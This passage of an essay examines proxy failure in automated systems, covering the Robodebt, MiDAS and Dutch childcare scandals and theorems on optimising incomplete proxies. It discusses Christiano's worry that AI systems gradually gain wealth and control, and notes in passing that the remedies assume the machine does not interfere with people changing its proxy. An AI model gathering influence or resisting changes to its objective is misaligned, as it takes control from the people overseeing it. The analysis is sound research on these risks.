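Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. A *principal*, such as a landowner, pays an *agent*, such as a manager, to act on their behalf. The agent knows and does things the principal can't see, and can therefore earn more than the job would otherwise pay. Economists call these extra earnings *agency rents*. The principal may also get less of what they wanted, which is called *agency failure*.

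The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Christiano's fears do not fit this research. Christiano seemed to be predicting that capable agents would leave people far worse off. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, yet they typically find only modest rents and failures in their models. Hanson finds it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the work that principals delegate. Suppose an estate produces 100 and its managers waste 10. If more capable managers double both figures, the owner receives 180 instead of 90.

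Hanson also imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage the kingdom. He doubted that the child would do worse by choosing more capable advisers. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, replied with examples of child rulers who were deposed. Richard III took the throne from Edward V of England, whom he was supposed to protect and probably had killed. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong added that advisers have overthrown many adult rulers too. A commenter replied that the important question is whether advisers overthrow child rulers more often. If they don't, a large gap in ability may not be what makes delegation dangerous.

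Armstrong argued more broadly that economic models assume strong institutions that punish agents who go too far. Davidson and his co-author replied that people would promptly notice if they couldn't enforce agreements with AI, and would stop using it. A reader objected that this assumes part of what is in dispute. Much of the optimistic view is open to the same objection, because it sometimes assumes prompt correction when it should argue for it.

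Davidson and his co-author found other limits in the research. Their extensive search turned up only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Daniel Garrett, an economist they consulted, said it would be easy to write a model in which a principal rewards lower carbon emissions without realising that the agent could achieve them by killing everyone. Economists rarely study such models because the conclusion follows immediately from the assumptions.

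Hanson answered that real employers are often unaware of what their employees could do, so if models ignored something important about this, other economists would have had a gap to fill. He also said he had never called the research strong evidence against high rents, and had claimed only that people who think AI is radically different should have to argue for it. That demand is reasonable, and easier to meet for a general AI that can think of actions its owners never imagined than for a program that ranks patients.

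Christiano replied that he did not expect unusually large rents. He thought AI would probably make people richer in absolute terms unless they came into conflict with it, but that the rents would gradually make AI systems rich too, leaving people with a smaller share of influence over the future. Suppose people own everything in an economy worth 100, and decades later the economy is worth 1,000 and AI systems control 700 of it. People would be three times as rich but would control only 30% of the wealth.

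Such a loss would be very hard to notice. The commenter who suggested the 90% figure imagined everyone alive having a great life but little control over what comes next, so no crisis would prompt people to act. About six other people interested in AI safety had heard this interpretation, and none shared it. Still, the reply helps Christiano only if AI can gather and keep wealth. Davidson and his co-author note that a system that people switch off after each task could not easily do so, and a credit-scoring model has no use for money.

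### Compared with human judgement

Replacing a proxy does not always help, because people may make worse decisions without it. Clarke gave biased predictive policing as an example of short-term incentives doing harm. Rohin Shah asked whether people would really prefer higher crime, higher costs and only human bias to lower crime, lower costs and a biased algorithm, though he did not claim to know the figures. Clarke agreed that the algorithm might sometimes be better, but said that choosing it could entrench it or set a precedent for more capable systems, whose mistakes would do more damage.

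The best-known attempt to measure such a trade-off is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors. Judges in New York City decide whether to jail defendants or release them before trial, and under state law they must consider the risk that a defendant will miss court. The researchers used records of about 758,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model to predict this risk from the current charge, criminal history and age. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released then failed to appear.

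A fair comparison is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and the researchers used this to make the comparison. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The model can choose 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The researchers know how the remaining 80 behaved and can compare them with the 80 whom the strict judge released.

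In a broader simulation, using the model reduced missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed appearances. These gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities.

Kleinberg and his co-authors warned, however, that the predicted outcome is only part of what judges value, a problem they call *omitted-payoff bias*. A judge may care much more about violent crime than about missed court dates, or may release a risky defendant because jail would leave her children without a parent. If decisions are measured only by predicted missed court dates, that release will look like a mistake. The researchers tested several other outcomes, including violent crime, and still found gains, but they could not test values that nobody had recorded. The figures also come from a simulation, so they do not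 show what would happen once judges, lawyers and defendants responded to the model.

The study supports the optimists' claim that an imperfect proxy can still improve on human judgement. It also shows how outsiders can find errors in a large set of recorded decisions. Shah made the related argument that machine-learning systems are easier to interpret than people. Another commenter, Ofer, disagreed because a newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, but it is hard to tell why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a particular post. Both have a point, since researchers can rerun a program on thousands of altered cases, but a person can give reasons that the records leave out.

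### Using AI to find the mistakes

Shah also thought people might use capable AI to improve their own reasoning, and so solve the problem in Part I more or less by default. A city council might ask an AI to list every way its police could reduce complaints without treating anyone better, then check the records for signs of each. Investigators without time to read 100,000 case files could have an AI pick out the ones that looked suspicious.

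This argument is more convincing than the general claim that people usually notice problems, because it explains how the ability to find errors could grow along with the systems that cause them. It is strongest when people can check the AI's suggestions. If an assistant flags 50 suspicious benefit decisions, a caseworker can read the files and call the families. If it recommends a new measure of how well a society is doing, people may have to wait decades to learn whether the advice was good. And if its developers trained it on users' approval, it may recommend whatever sounds most persuasive. Better reasoning also won't give an agency a motive to replace a formula that saves it money, although it may give the agency's opponents a much stronger case in court.

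## Whether the recorded harms of government and insurance systems are proxy failures

Benefits agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands have each wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of taking money they were not owed, and software played a part in every case. These cases look like the best evidence that simple systems are enough to do severe harm. A sceptic can reply that the harm may have come from more ordinary problems, such as faulty software, an unlawful policy or the lack of a workable way to appeal. The remedy would then be better testing, lawful government or accessible courts, and Goodhart's law would have little to do with the harm.

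### Telling proxy failure from other mistakes

A harm reasonably counts as a proxy failure if it meets three conditions. First, the organisation used a measurable stand-in for what it wanted to know or achieve. Second, relying on that stand-in, or pressure to raise it, caused the harm. Third, a better measure would have prevented the harm.

Suppose a city uses cameras to fine people who drive in bus lanes. If a software fault swaps two digits in the number plates, the wrong people get fines. This is a plain error, because the system would not have hurt them if it had worked as designed. If the cameras work but the council sets the fine at $5,000, the harm comes from the penalty, and more accurate cameras would not help. But if the city pays a contractor for each fine, and the contractor puts its cameras where the road markings have faded, this is a proxy failure, because the number of fines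 no longer reflects how well the city keeps its bus lanes clear.

A "better measure" must be one the organisation could realistically have obtained, because perfect knowledge would prevent almost any injustice. The comparison should also leave the law, the penalties and the appeal system unchanged. The American hospital software that ranked patients by cost clearly counts as a proxy failure, since most of the bias disappeared when its makers changed what it predicted. Other cases are harder to classify because a harm can have several causes and might not have happened without all of them.

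### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover money from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved, describes how it worked. The department took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If this average was higher than the earnings the person had reported for a fortnight, the department invited them to show that their report was correct. If they couldn't, it demanded repayment.

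But the benefit depends on earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit is $600 a fortnight for someone with no earnings and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100.

| | Each of 13 fortnights in work | Each of 13 fortnights out of work |
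|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings, correctly reported | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit the average implies | No discrepancy to pursue | $150 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

She reported everything truthfully and was paid the correct amount, yet she appears to owe 13 × $450, or $5,850. The errors don't cancel out, because the average moves earnings from fortnights when she received no benefit into fortnights when she did.

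Someone who earned $1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights and hid it would produce the same discrepancy, so nobody can use the average alone to tell the two people apart. If 300 of an agency's clients work irregularly and 50 hide their earnings, it will flag all 350 and be wrong about 300. The social security researcher Peter Whiteford, whose analysis ANU Reporter describes, points out that the process assumed people had stable earnings all year, and that experts had long known many people on benefits did not.

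The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's summary of the findings, the Department of Social Services had advised that the proposed use of averaging was unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention the averaging or the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while the proposal was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct and found no corruption by the other four people it investigated.

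According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment on the first class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government asserted at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,070 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of roughly $1,970 each. Some of these people did owe something, so the number who owed nothing is smaller than 433,000. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) has a separate category for people whose debts were at least as large as the amount the government had taken, once officials had recalculated them by other means.

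The worst harm linked to the scheme was loss of life. The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after becoming caught up in the scheme, and it knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from one of the department's letters.

Compensation has taken much longer than the scheme lasted. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the 2022 payments at about $112 million. Evidence from the inquiry led to an appeal, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million. The judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) lists "fiasco in public administration" among its subjects. About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily (2026), so the average would be $3,800 each before any deductions. The government agreed to the new settlement without admitting liability, although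 it had conceded in the first case that debts based on averaging had no proper legal basis. The law firm running the settlement expects to make fixed payments by March 2027 and to begin paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028.

Robodebt meets the test for a proxy failure. The scheme used averaged income as a proxy for fortnightly income, which produced false debts even when the software worked as designed. Payslips or bank records would have shown what people had really earned. The scheme's illegality was a separate wrong. Even if Parliament had authorised averaging in advance, the casual worker in the example would still have had to repay $5,850 that she had needed when she had no work. The proxy was wrong from the start, and the failure is closest to the regressional kind, because an agency that pursues large discrepancies selects people with uneven earnings as well as people who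 lied.

A second proxy, projected savings, helps to explain why officials adopted such a method. The scheme belonged to a package meant to save $1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, while Eureka Street reports that the government expected $1.7 billion in revenue from Robodebt. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, on the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Projected savings are a poor measure of how much people owe. If officials prefer the method with the highest projected savings, they will tend to choose one that overstates the debts.

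An explanation based on the savings target is closer to Goodhart's law in the strict sense, and the scheme's finances support it. In *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Albanese read out the inquiry's estimate that the scheme cost $971 million to run and wind up, and saved $406 million. But the evidence that the savings target was a cause concerns officials' motives, and is less direct than the evidence against averaging, which anyone can check with arithmetic.

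### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013 to process unemployment claims and detect fraud. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to figures in Michigan Building Trades (2017). Even if every unreviewed case was fraud, MiDAS wrongly flagged 39% of the total.

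Other error rates come from different samples. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state auditor's finding that fraud decisions were upheld in only 8% of appeals. People who know they are innocent are probably more likely to appeal, so that figure alone could exaggerate the problem. The 93% figure is better evidence because officials reopened those cases themselves, though it is unclear how closely they resembled the rest.

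The penalties could be ruinous. Theresa Martin, who had claimed benefits while underemployed in 2013, told Northern Express that she was billed almost $9,000. She was later exonerated. Her lawyer said that the system found fraud automatically and tried to collect penalties without any legal finding of guilt. But many of the accused had not paid by the time the state cleared them. The state owed refunds in 13% of the cases it had reversed, and by May 2017 it had paid back $722,093 (State of Michigan, 2017). Far more people were therefore accused than lost money to the agency, although a false accusation of fraud is itself a harm.

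It is much less clear that a proxy was at fault. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a major fault in importing data. The system often accused people without all the information it needed. This is an ordinary error, and a better definition of fraud would not have helped when that information was missing.

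The case still involves a proxy. Fraud involves dishonesty, but a mismatch between records may only mean that someone filled in a form wrongly. If the agency treated mismatches as fraud, its proxy was wrong from the start. Bridge Michigan reports that claimants' inadvertent errors accounted for 78% of the state's improper benefit denials in 2020, which shows how common honest mistakes are. Measuring the harm this proxy did would require separating false accusations caused by missing data from those in which the data were complete and the agency mistook an error for a lie.

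In either case, much of the harm came from the absence of checks. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give people proper notice of the accusations, so they could not appeal in time. Bridge Michigan reports that MiDAS was designed to operate without human oversight, and that the state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017 and made a payout in autumn 2022.

Steve Gray, a critic of MiDAS who became director of the agency in 2019, suspected that low payouts were the aim. The share of jobless people in Michigan who qualified for benefits had fallen from 40% to 27%, and he said the low rate "was baked into the system". The state had also tightened its eligibility laws two years before introducing MiDAS, so the fall can't be attributed to the software alone. If Gray is right, the system worked as intended and the harm resulted from policy. On present evidence, MiDAS is mainly a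 case of faulty data and missing safeguards, with a crude proxy for dishonesty as a likely contributor.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters, stopped their benefits and demanded large repayments. NL Times (2026) lists serious financial trouble, divorces and children removed from their parents' custody among the results. The scandal brought down the government of Prime Minister Mark Rutte.

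From 2013 the authority used a *risk classification model* to choose which applications to examine. According to IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, the self-learning model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality. Amnesty International (2021) reports that parents whom the model selected had their benefits suspended and were investigated. Being on a separate blacklist also raised a parent's risk score, according to a Politico article in the AI Incident Database.

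The model was trained to find incorrect applications rather than fraudulent ones, so it would flag parents who had misread a form as well as those who had lied. If people with a second nationality made more mistakes on Dutch forms, perhaps because Dutch was not their first language, the model could rate them as higher risk even if they were no less honest than other applicants. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the country's data protection regulator found the processing of dual nationality "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper" and imposed a fine of €2.75 million. That finding concerns how the authority used the data and does not establish that discrimination determined the outcome of every file.

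A better model would still have left many families in ruin because of what happened after selection. BTW Media points out that selection was not a final decision. It exposed parents to demands for documents and to an all-or-nothing approach to repayment. Suppose a parent received €12,000 in a year and could not document €300 of her own share of the childcare costs. A proportionate rule might reclaim a few hundred euros, but an all-or-nothing rule would reclaim all €12,000, whether a model, a civil servant or a lottery had picked her file. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, did little to soften this. It upheld judgments against parents, and Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) quotes the head of the data protection regulator calling its rulings "of an unprecedented seriousness".

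The risk score therefore explains much of who was harmed, but much less of how severe the harm was. The unequal exposure of people with a second nationality passes the test as a proxy failure, one in which the proxy was wrong from the start. The size of the repayments does not pass, because a perfectly accurate list of parents with incomplete paperwork would have led to the same demands.

Amnesty International also reports that the authority had to prove its methods efficient by seizing enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the methods' costs. Money recovered is a bad proxy for fraud prevented, and an all-or-nothing rule makes the amount recovered far easier to increase. In the example, the authority would recover as much from an honest parent who misplaced a receipt as from a fraudster who invented a year of childcare. This is a plausible case of Goodhart's law in the strict sense.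 Confirming it would require evidence that the target made staff harsher, since harsh enforcement was already part of the law.

Even the number of victims is uncertain. The government expected several thousand when it decided on compensation in 2020, but 44,000 people eventually received it. NL Times reports that unnamed sources told a Dutch newspaper that at least 20,000 of these people were not victims and that senior officials ignored warnings about this. If this is true, and each received at least €30,000, the state paid at least €600 million to the wrong people. About 24,000 people would still have been wronged, several times as many as the government first expected.

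### Software that predicts or reviews medical care

The harms in US health insurance are more recent and less well established. The most prominent lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth developed to predict how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, claiming that it used the tool to wrongly deny care to members of its Medicare Advantage plans, privately run plans within the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people.

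Most claims about nH Predict are still allegations. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the news outlet STAT, which claimed that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected number of days. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the lawsuit also alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who didn't follow the projections, and that patients had to pay up to $70,000 themselves. UnitedHealth calls the tool a guide.

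No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). An order in March 2026 required UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents about the tool but did not decide the merits (HMP Global, *It’s Getting Hot in Here for Payers*, 2026). By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026).

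The one relevant official finding came in June 2026, when the health department's inspector general reported that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS Health refused requests for several kinds of post-hospital care more often than other insurers did. The inspector general flagged naviHealth in both of its reports, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge dismisses UnitedHealth's defamation lawsuit against the Guardian*. High refusal rates are a reason to examine the tool, but they do not show that it caused the refusals or that the refusals were wrong.

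If the alleged goal of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast existed, nH Predict would be a much purer example of Goodhart's law than Robodebt. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. A forecast might be quite accurate while doctors remain free to depart from it. Once managers reward staff for matching it, stays will match the forecast whether or not patients have recovered, and the forecast will look more accurate. A better forecasting model would not fix this as long as staff had to match its forecasts, but measuring how patients fared after discharge might. An insurer also saves money when stays are shorter, however, so a court could conclude that the tool served the company's purpose and that the problem was this purpose rather than the proxy.

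Medicare's own experiment is easier to assess because its payment rules are public. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run for six years. It covers traditional Medicare, which the government runs and which has rarely required approval before treatment. Doctors must now seek approval for services such as steroid injections in the spine and some skin substitutes, or face a review before Medicare pays them. Six private companies use AI to help check the requests.

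The pilot is partly a response to an earlier proxy failure. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so providers can earn more by supplying more services, or more expensive ones, whether or not patients need them. The Financial Express article *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites an analysis in which average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024.

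The new scheme's payments to reviewers could create the opposite problem. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, pays a company for a refusal if the request did not meet Medicare's criteria and nobody has overturned the decision on resubmission or appeal. The payment depends on what Medicare would usually have spent. *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*, written by health economists in The Independent, says that companies are paid more when they deny more. The scheme uses refusals that stand as a proxy for its goal of avoiding useless care.

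CMS has tried to keep the proxy accurate. Licensed clinicians must make any recommendation not to pay, and the National Law Review describes rules that let CMS take back a payment after a successful appeal and adjust payments for quality. These safeguards work best when people contest bad decisions. Suppose a company refuses 100 requests, 30 of them wrongly, and doctors successfully contest 10 of those 30. CMS can take back the payments for those 10, but the company keeps its payments for the other 20 wrongful refusals. Independent clinicians could test the proxy much better by reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

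Early results don't show whether the prior authorization pilot has failed, because a successful programme and a harmful one would both be likely to reduce services. Researchers compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the first six months. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, relative to earlier levels. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

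The evidence of poor administration is better. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection, after he was sent home the first time because of a new approval requirement. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* cites records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit, which show that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or plans to correct problems, including slow responses and technical failures. These are faults in running the programme, and they would be just as bad if CMS paid the companies a flat fee.

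A U.S. House committee voted in June 2026 to bar federal funding for the pilot (National Law Review, *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?*, 2026), but the pilot was still operating in November. WISeR has the incentives described by Goodhart's law, but so far there is no proof that they have led to wrongful refusals.

### Simple rules and the burden of proof

The harms that official inquiries have established most firmly required very little intelligence from the software. Robodebt's central operation was to divide a number by 26. The known faults in MiDAS were missing data and missing oversight. The Dutch authority used a model that learned from examples, but the all-or-nothing approach that turned small mistakes into enormous debts did not depend on it. So far, the evidence of harm is weakest for the more sophisticated systems in US health insurance. This may be partly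 because harm takes time to establish, since it took years of litigation and inquiry to determine what happened in Australia, and WISeR is less than a year old.

In all three benefits cases, the accused had to do much of the work of clearing themselves. Robodebt went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips that were at least four years old to rebut the department's figure. Shorten said that victims "had the onus of proof reversed". Michigan's claimants often did not learn of an accusation in time to answer it. Dutch parents had to document their costs fully or lose the whole benefit.

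A bad proxy brings people under false suspicion, but how many of them end up paying depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a program sends out 100,000 letters and 80,000 of them are wrong. If recipients must disprove the claim, and 40% of those wrongly accused miss the letter, lack the records or give up, there will be 32,000 false debts. Halving the program's errors would reduce that to 16,000. If officials instead had to find evidence before demanding money, they might catch 95% of the original 80,000 mistakes, which would leave 4,000 false debts.

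Each cause multiplies the other's effect, so neither has a fixed share of the blame. In Robodebt, both were probably necessary for harm on that scale. If the department had used averaging only to decide whose payslips to check, most of the false debts would never have existed. If it had still demanded that people prove their innocence but had compared real fortnightly earnings, honest recipients would have had nothing to disprove. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme addressed both causes, recommending that agencies that automate decisions publish their rules for independent experts to examine and give people a clear way to seek review.

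In MiDAS and the Dutch repayments, the burden of proof and the missing safeguards probably caused more of the harm than the choice of measure, so the sceptic is right about much of the record. But Robodebt refutes the claim that severe harm to identifiable people requires general intelligence. It combined a crude average, a government's authority to collect debts and a demand that people prove the average wrong. This produced unlawful claims against about 433,000 people.

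## When optimising a proxy becomes harmful: the mathematical results

Robodebt's averaging formula was wrong from the start. Several theorems cover a different case, in which a proxy begins as a reasonable guide but fails because someone optimises it too hard. Since a theorem states all its assumptions, we can check whether general intelligence is one of them.

### A proxy that leaves something out

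*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values L attributes of the world and relies on a machine to change the world. The person's utility, U, rises with every attribute. A shared limit on resources, written C(s) ≤ 0 for a state of the world s, prevents all the attributes from being high at once, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The machine's proxy includes only J of the L attributes. The machine can change the world in any way the resource limit allows, and it continues until the proxy is as high as possible.

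Suppose a town has a budget of 10 to divide between road repairs, a, and clean water, b. The value of this spending is √a + √b, so each extra unit spent on either one adds less value than the one before. The town starts by spending 1 on each and gives a planning program a proxy that includes only a.

| a (the proxy) | b | √a + √b | ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.24 | 1.61 |
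| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | falls without bound |

The program first spends the 8 unused units, and value doubles from 2 to 4. After that, more money for roads can come only from water. Moving the last unit from water to roads adds about 0.16 to the value of roads and takes 1 from the value of water, so the total falls to about 3.16. The last column uses logarithms instead of square roots, which suit things that nobody can do without. With logarithms, value falls without bound as spending on water approaches zero.

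Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, so optimisation would not have finished.

That minimum isn't always disastrous, so the main theorem adds a condition. For every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u must be *compact*. Loosely, this means that changing the world in any one direction eventually leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. If the condition holds, completely optimising any incomplete proxy will push utility down to any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, this guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete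 proxy.

Diminishing returns are usually enough to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The condition holds if utility and resource use are both simple sums over the attributes, each sensitivity declines towards zero as its attribute grows, and the resources needed to increase an attribute never fall close to zero. When the town reaches (9,1), water is three times as sensitive as roads, but optimising the proxy still puts the next unit into roads.

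The severity of the harm depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. If value is calculated with square roots, it never drops below 3.16, even when spending on water reaches zero. If it is calculated with logarithms, a law guaranteeing at least 0.1 for water would stop the decline at −0.01, about where the town started. A minimum like this limits the harm however hard the program optimises.

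Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a content recommender. It has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being), and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the system puts everything into revenue and engagement, and the other two can't go below zero, the total falls to about 14.

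In the NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer took the theorem to mean roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. That makes the result sound less surprising, but it leaves out the important point that any proxy that omits something is enough, even if no one chose a perverse one. The objection in the review summary, that the results may not apply well to current real-world settings, is harder to answer.

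### The remedies that the model supports

One remedy is to prevent the machine from changing anything the proxy omits. The town's program would then stop at (9,1), with a value of 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that under this restriction, with a suitable proxy, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that the restriction is hard to impose, because the set of things the machine must leave alone is large and partly unknown.

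People can also change the proxy as they go. If the town switches the proxy from roads to water at (9,1), the program will move money back, and value will rise until it reaches 4.47 at (5,5), the best the town can afford. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated updating of this kind brings steady improvement on three assumptions:

- The machine reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy.
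- The proxy always includes the attributes that are currently most sensitive.
- The machine changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy.

Without the assumption about waste, the machine might ruin the water supply for a negligible gain in roads, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The two remedies work best together. If the machine holds everything else constant while people repeatedly choose a proxy made up of the most and least sensitive attributes, the process converges on the best state that the available resources allow. These results all assume that the machine does not interfere with people's ability to change the proxy.

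### A better condition for harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it does not ensure that optimisation leaves anyone worse off; the town, for example, starts at 2 and ends at 3.16. It is also too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. The theorem therefore does not apply if there is a limit to how bad life can get, even though optimising a proxy can still do damage up to that limit.

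Neth offers two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Fully optimising the proxy then can't maximise true utility. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current state. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

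The town satisfies Minimal Balance because its best state is (5,5). If it starts at (1,1), it does not satisfy Actual Balance, since even (10,0) is an improvement. If it starts at (5,5), it satisfies Actual Balance, and the program reduces value from 4.47 to 3.16. The break-even point for an even split is (2.5,2.5), where the town uses half its budget. A crude target can therefore help a town that uses its resources badly, even though it would harm a well-run one.

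Neth also defines two measures of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best state and the state that optimising the proxy produces. For the town, this is 1.31. *Actual proxy loss* compares the final state with the starting point. If the town starts at (1,1), this is −1.16, which means a gain. Measuring everything that matters would be worthwhile if the loss from doing so were less than 1.31.

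Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Optimisation drives omitted attributes to their minimum, and Actual Balance is the assumption that such states are worse than the present. But this also makes it more useful than compactness, because people can ask whether a real hospital or school would be worse off than it is now if it lost everything its target omits.

Neth is sceptical of the remedies. Updating the proxy as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose requires measuring every attribute and its sensitivity, and people use proxies because they can't do that. Neth suggests instead that people stop optimising when life seems to be getting worse and then look for a better proxy. They would need to know only whether life is getting worse, but even this can be hard to tell if harm is delayed or has other causes. Neth's results, like those they build on, concern the long run and do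 not show how soon harm occurs.

### When the error has a heavy tail

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also models the proxy M as the goal G plus a measurement error E. It examines how the correlation between proxy and goal changes when only the highest-scoring candidates are kept and that fraction shrinks. The paper calls the result *weak* Goodhart if further optimisation becomes useless, and *strong* Goodhart if the correlation turns negative and further optimisation becomes harmful.

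The result depends mainly on how common very large errors are. Suppose the goal follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a candidate scores 10. If the error follows the same bell curve, a goal value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as a goal value of 0 with an error of 10. Suppose instead that large errors follow a *power law*, a common kind of heavy tail, in which errors of about 10 are one sixteenth as common as errors of about 5. A goal value of 0 with an error of 10 is then about 17,000 times as likely as the even split, so an extreme score gives almost no information about the goal.

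El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results for several combinations:

| Goal | Error | What happens under extreme selection |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Correlation fades very slowly and the goal keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Correlation reaches zero and the goal stays on a plateau |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Correlation turns negative, and the goal rises and then falls |
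| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The proxy becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Correlation turns negative |

The point at which selecting on a proxy stops helping can depend heavily on how the goal and the proxy's errors are distributed. Suppose the overall correlation between proxy and goal is 0.99. With bell curves, the approximation implies that the proxy remains informative until selection reaches about one candidate in 50 billion. With a bounded goal and power-law errors, it suggests that selecting fewer than the top 14% may be counterproductive. The approximation is a rough guide, since in one case with a power-law goal, the harmful effect appears only at about one in four million.

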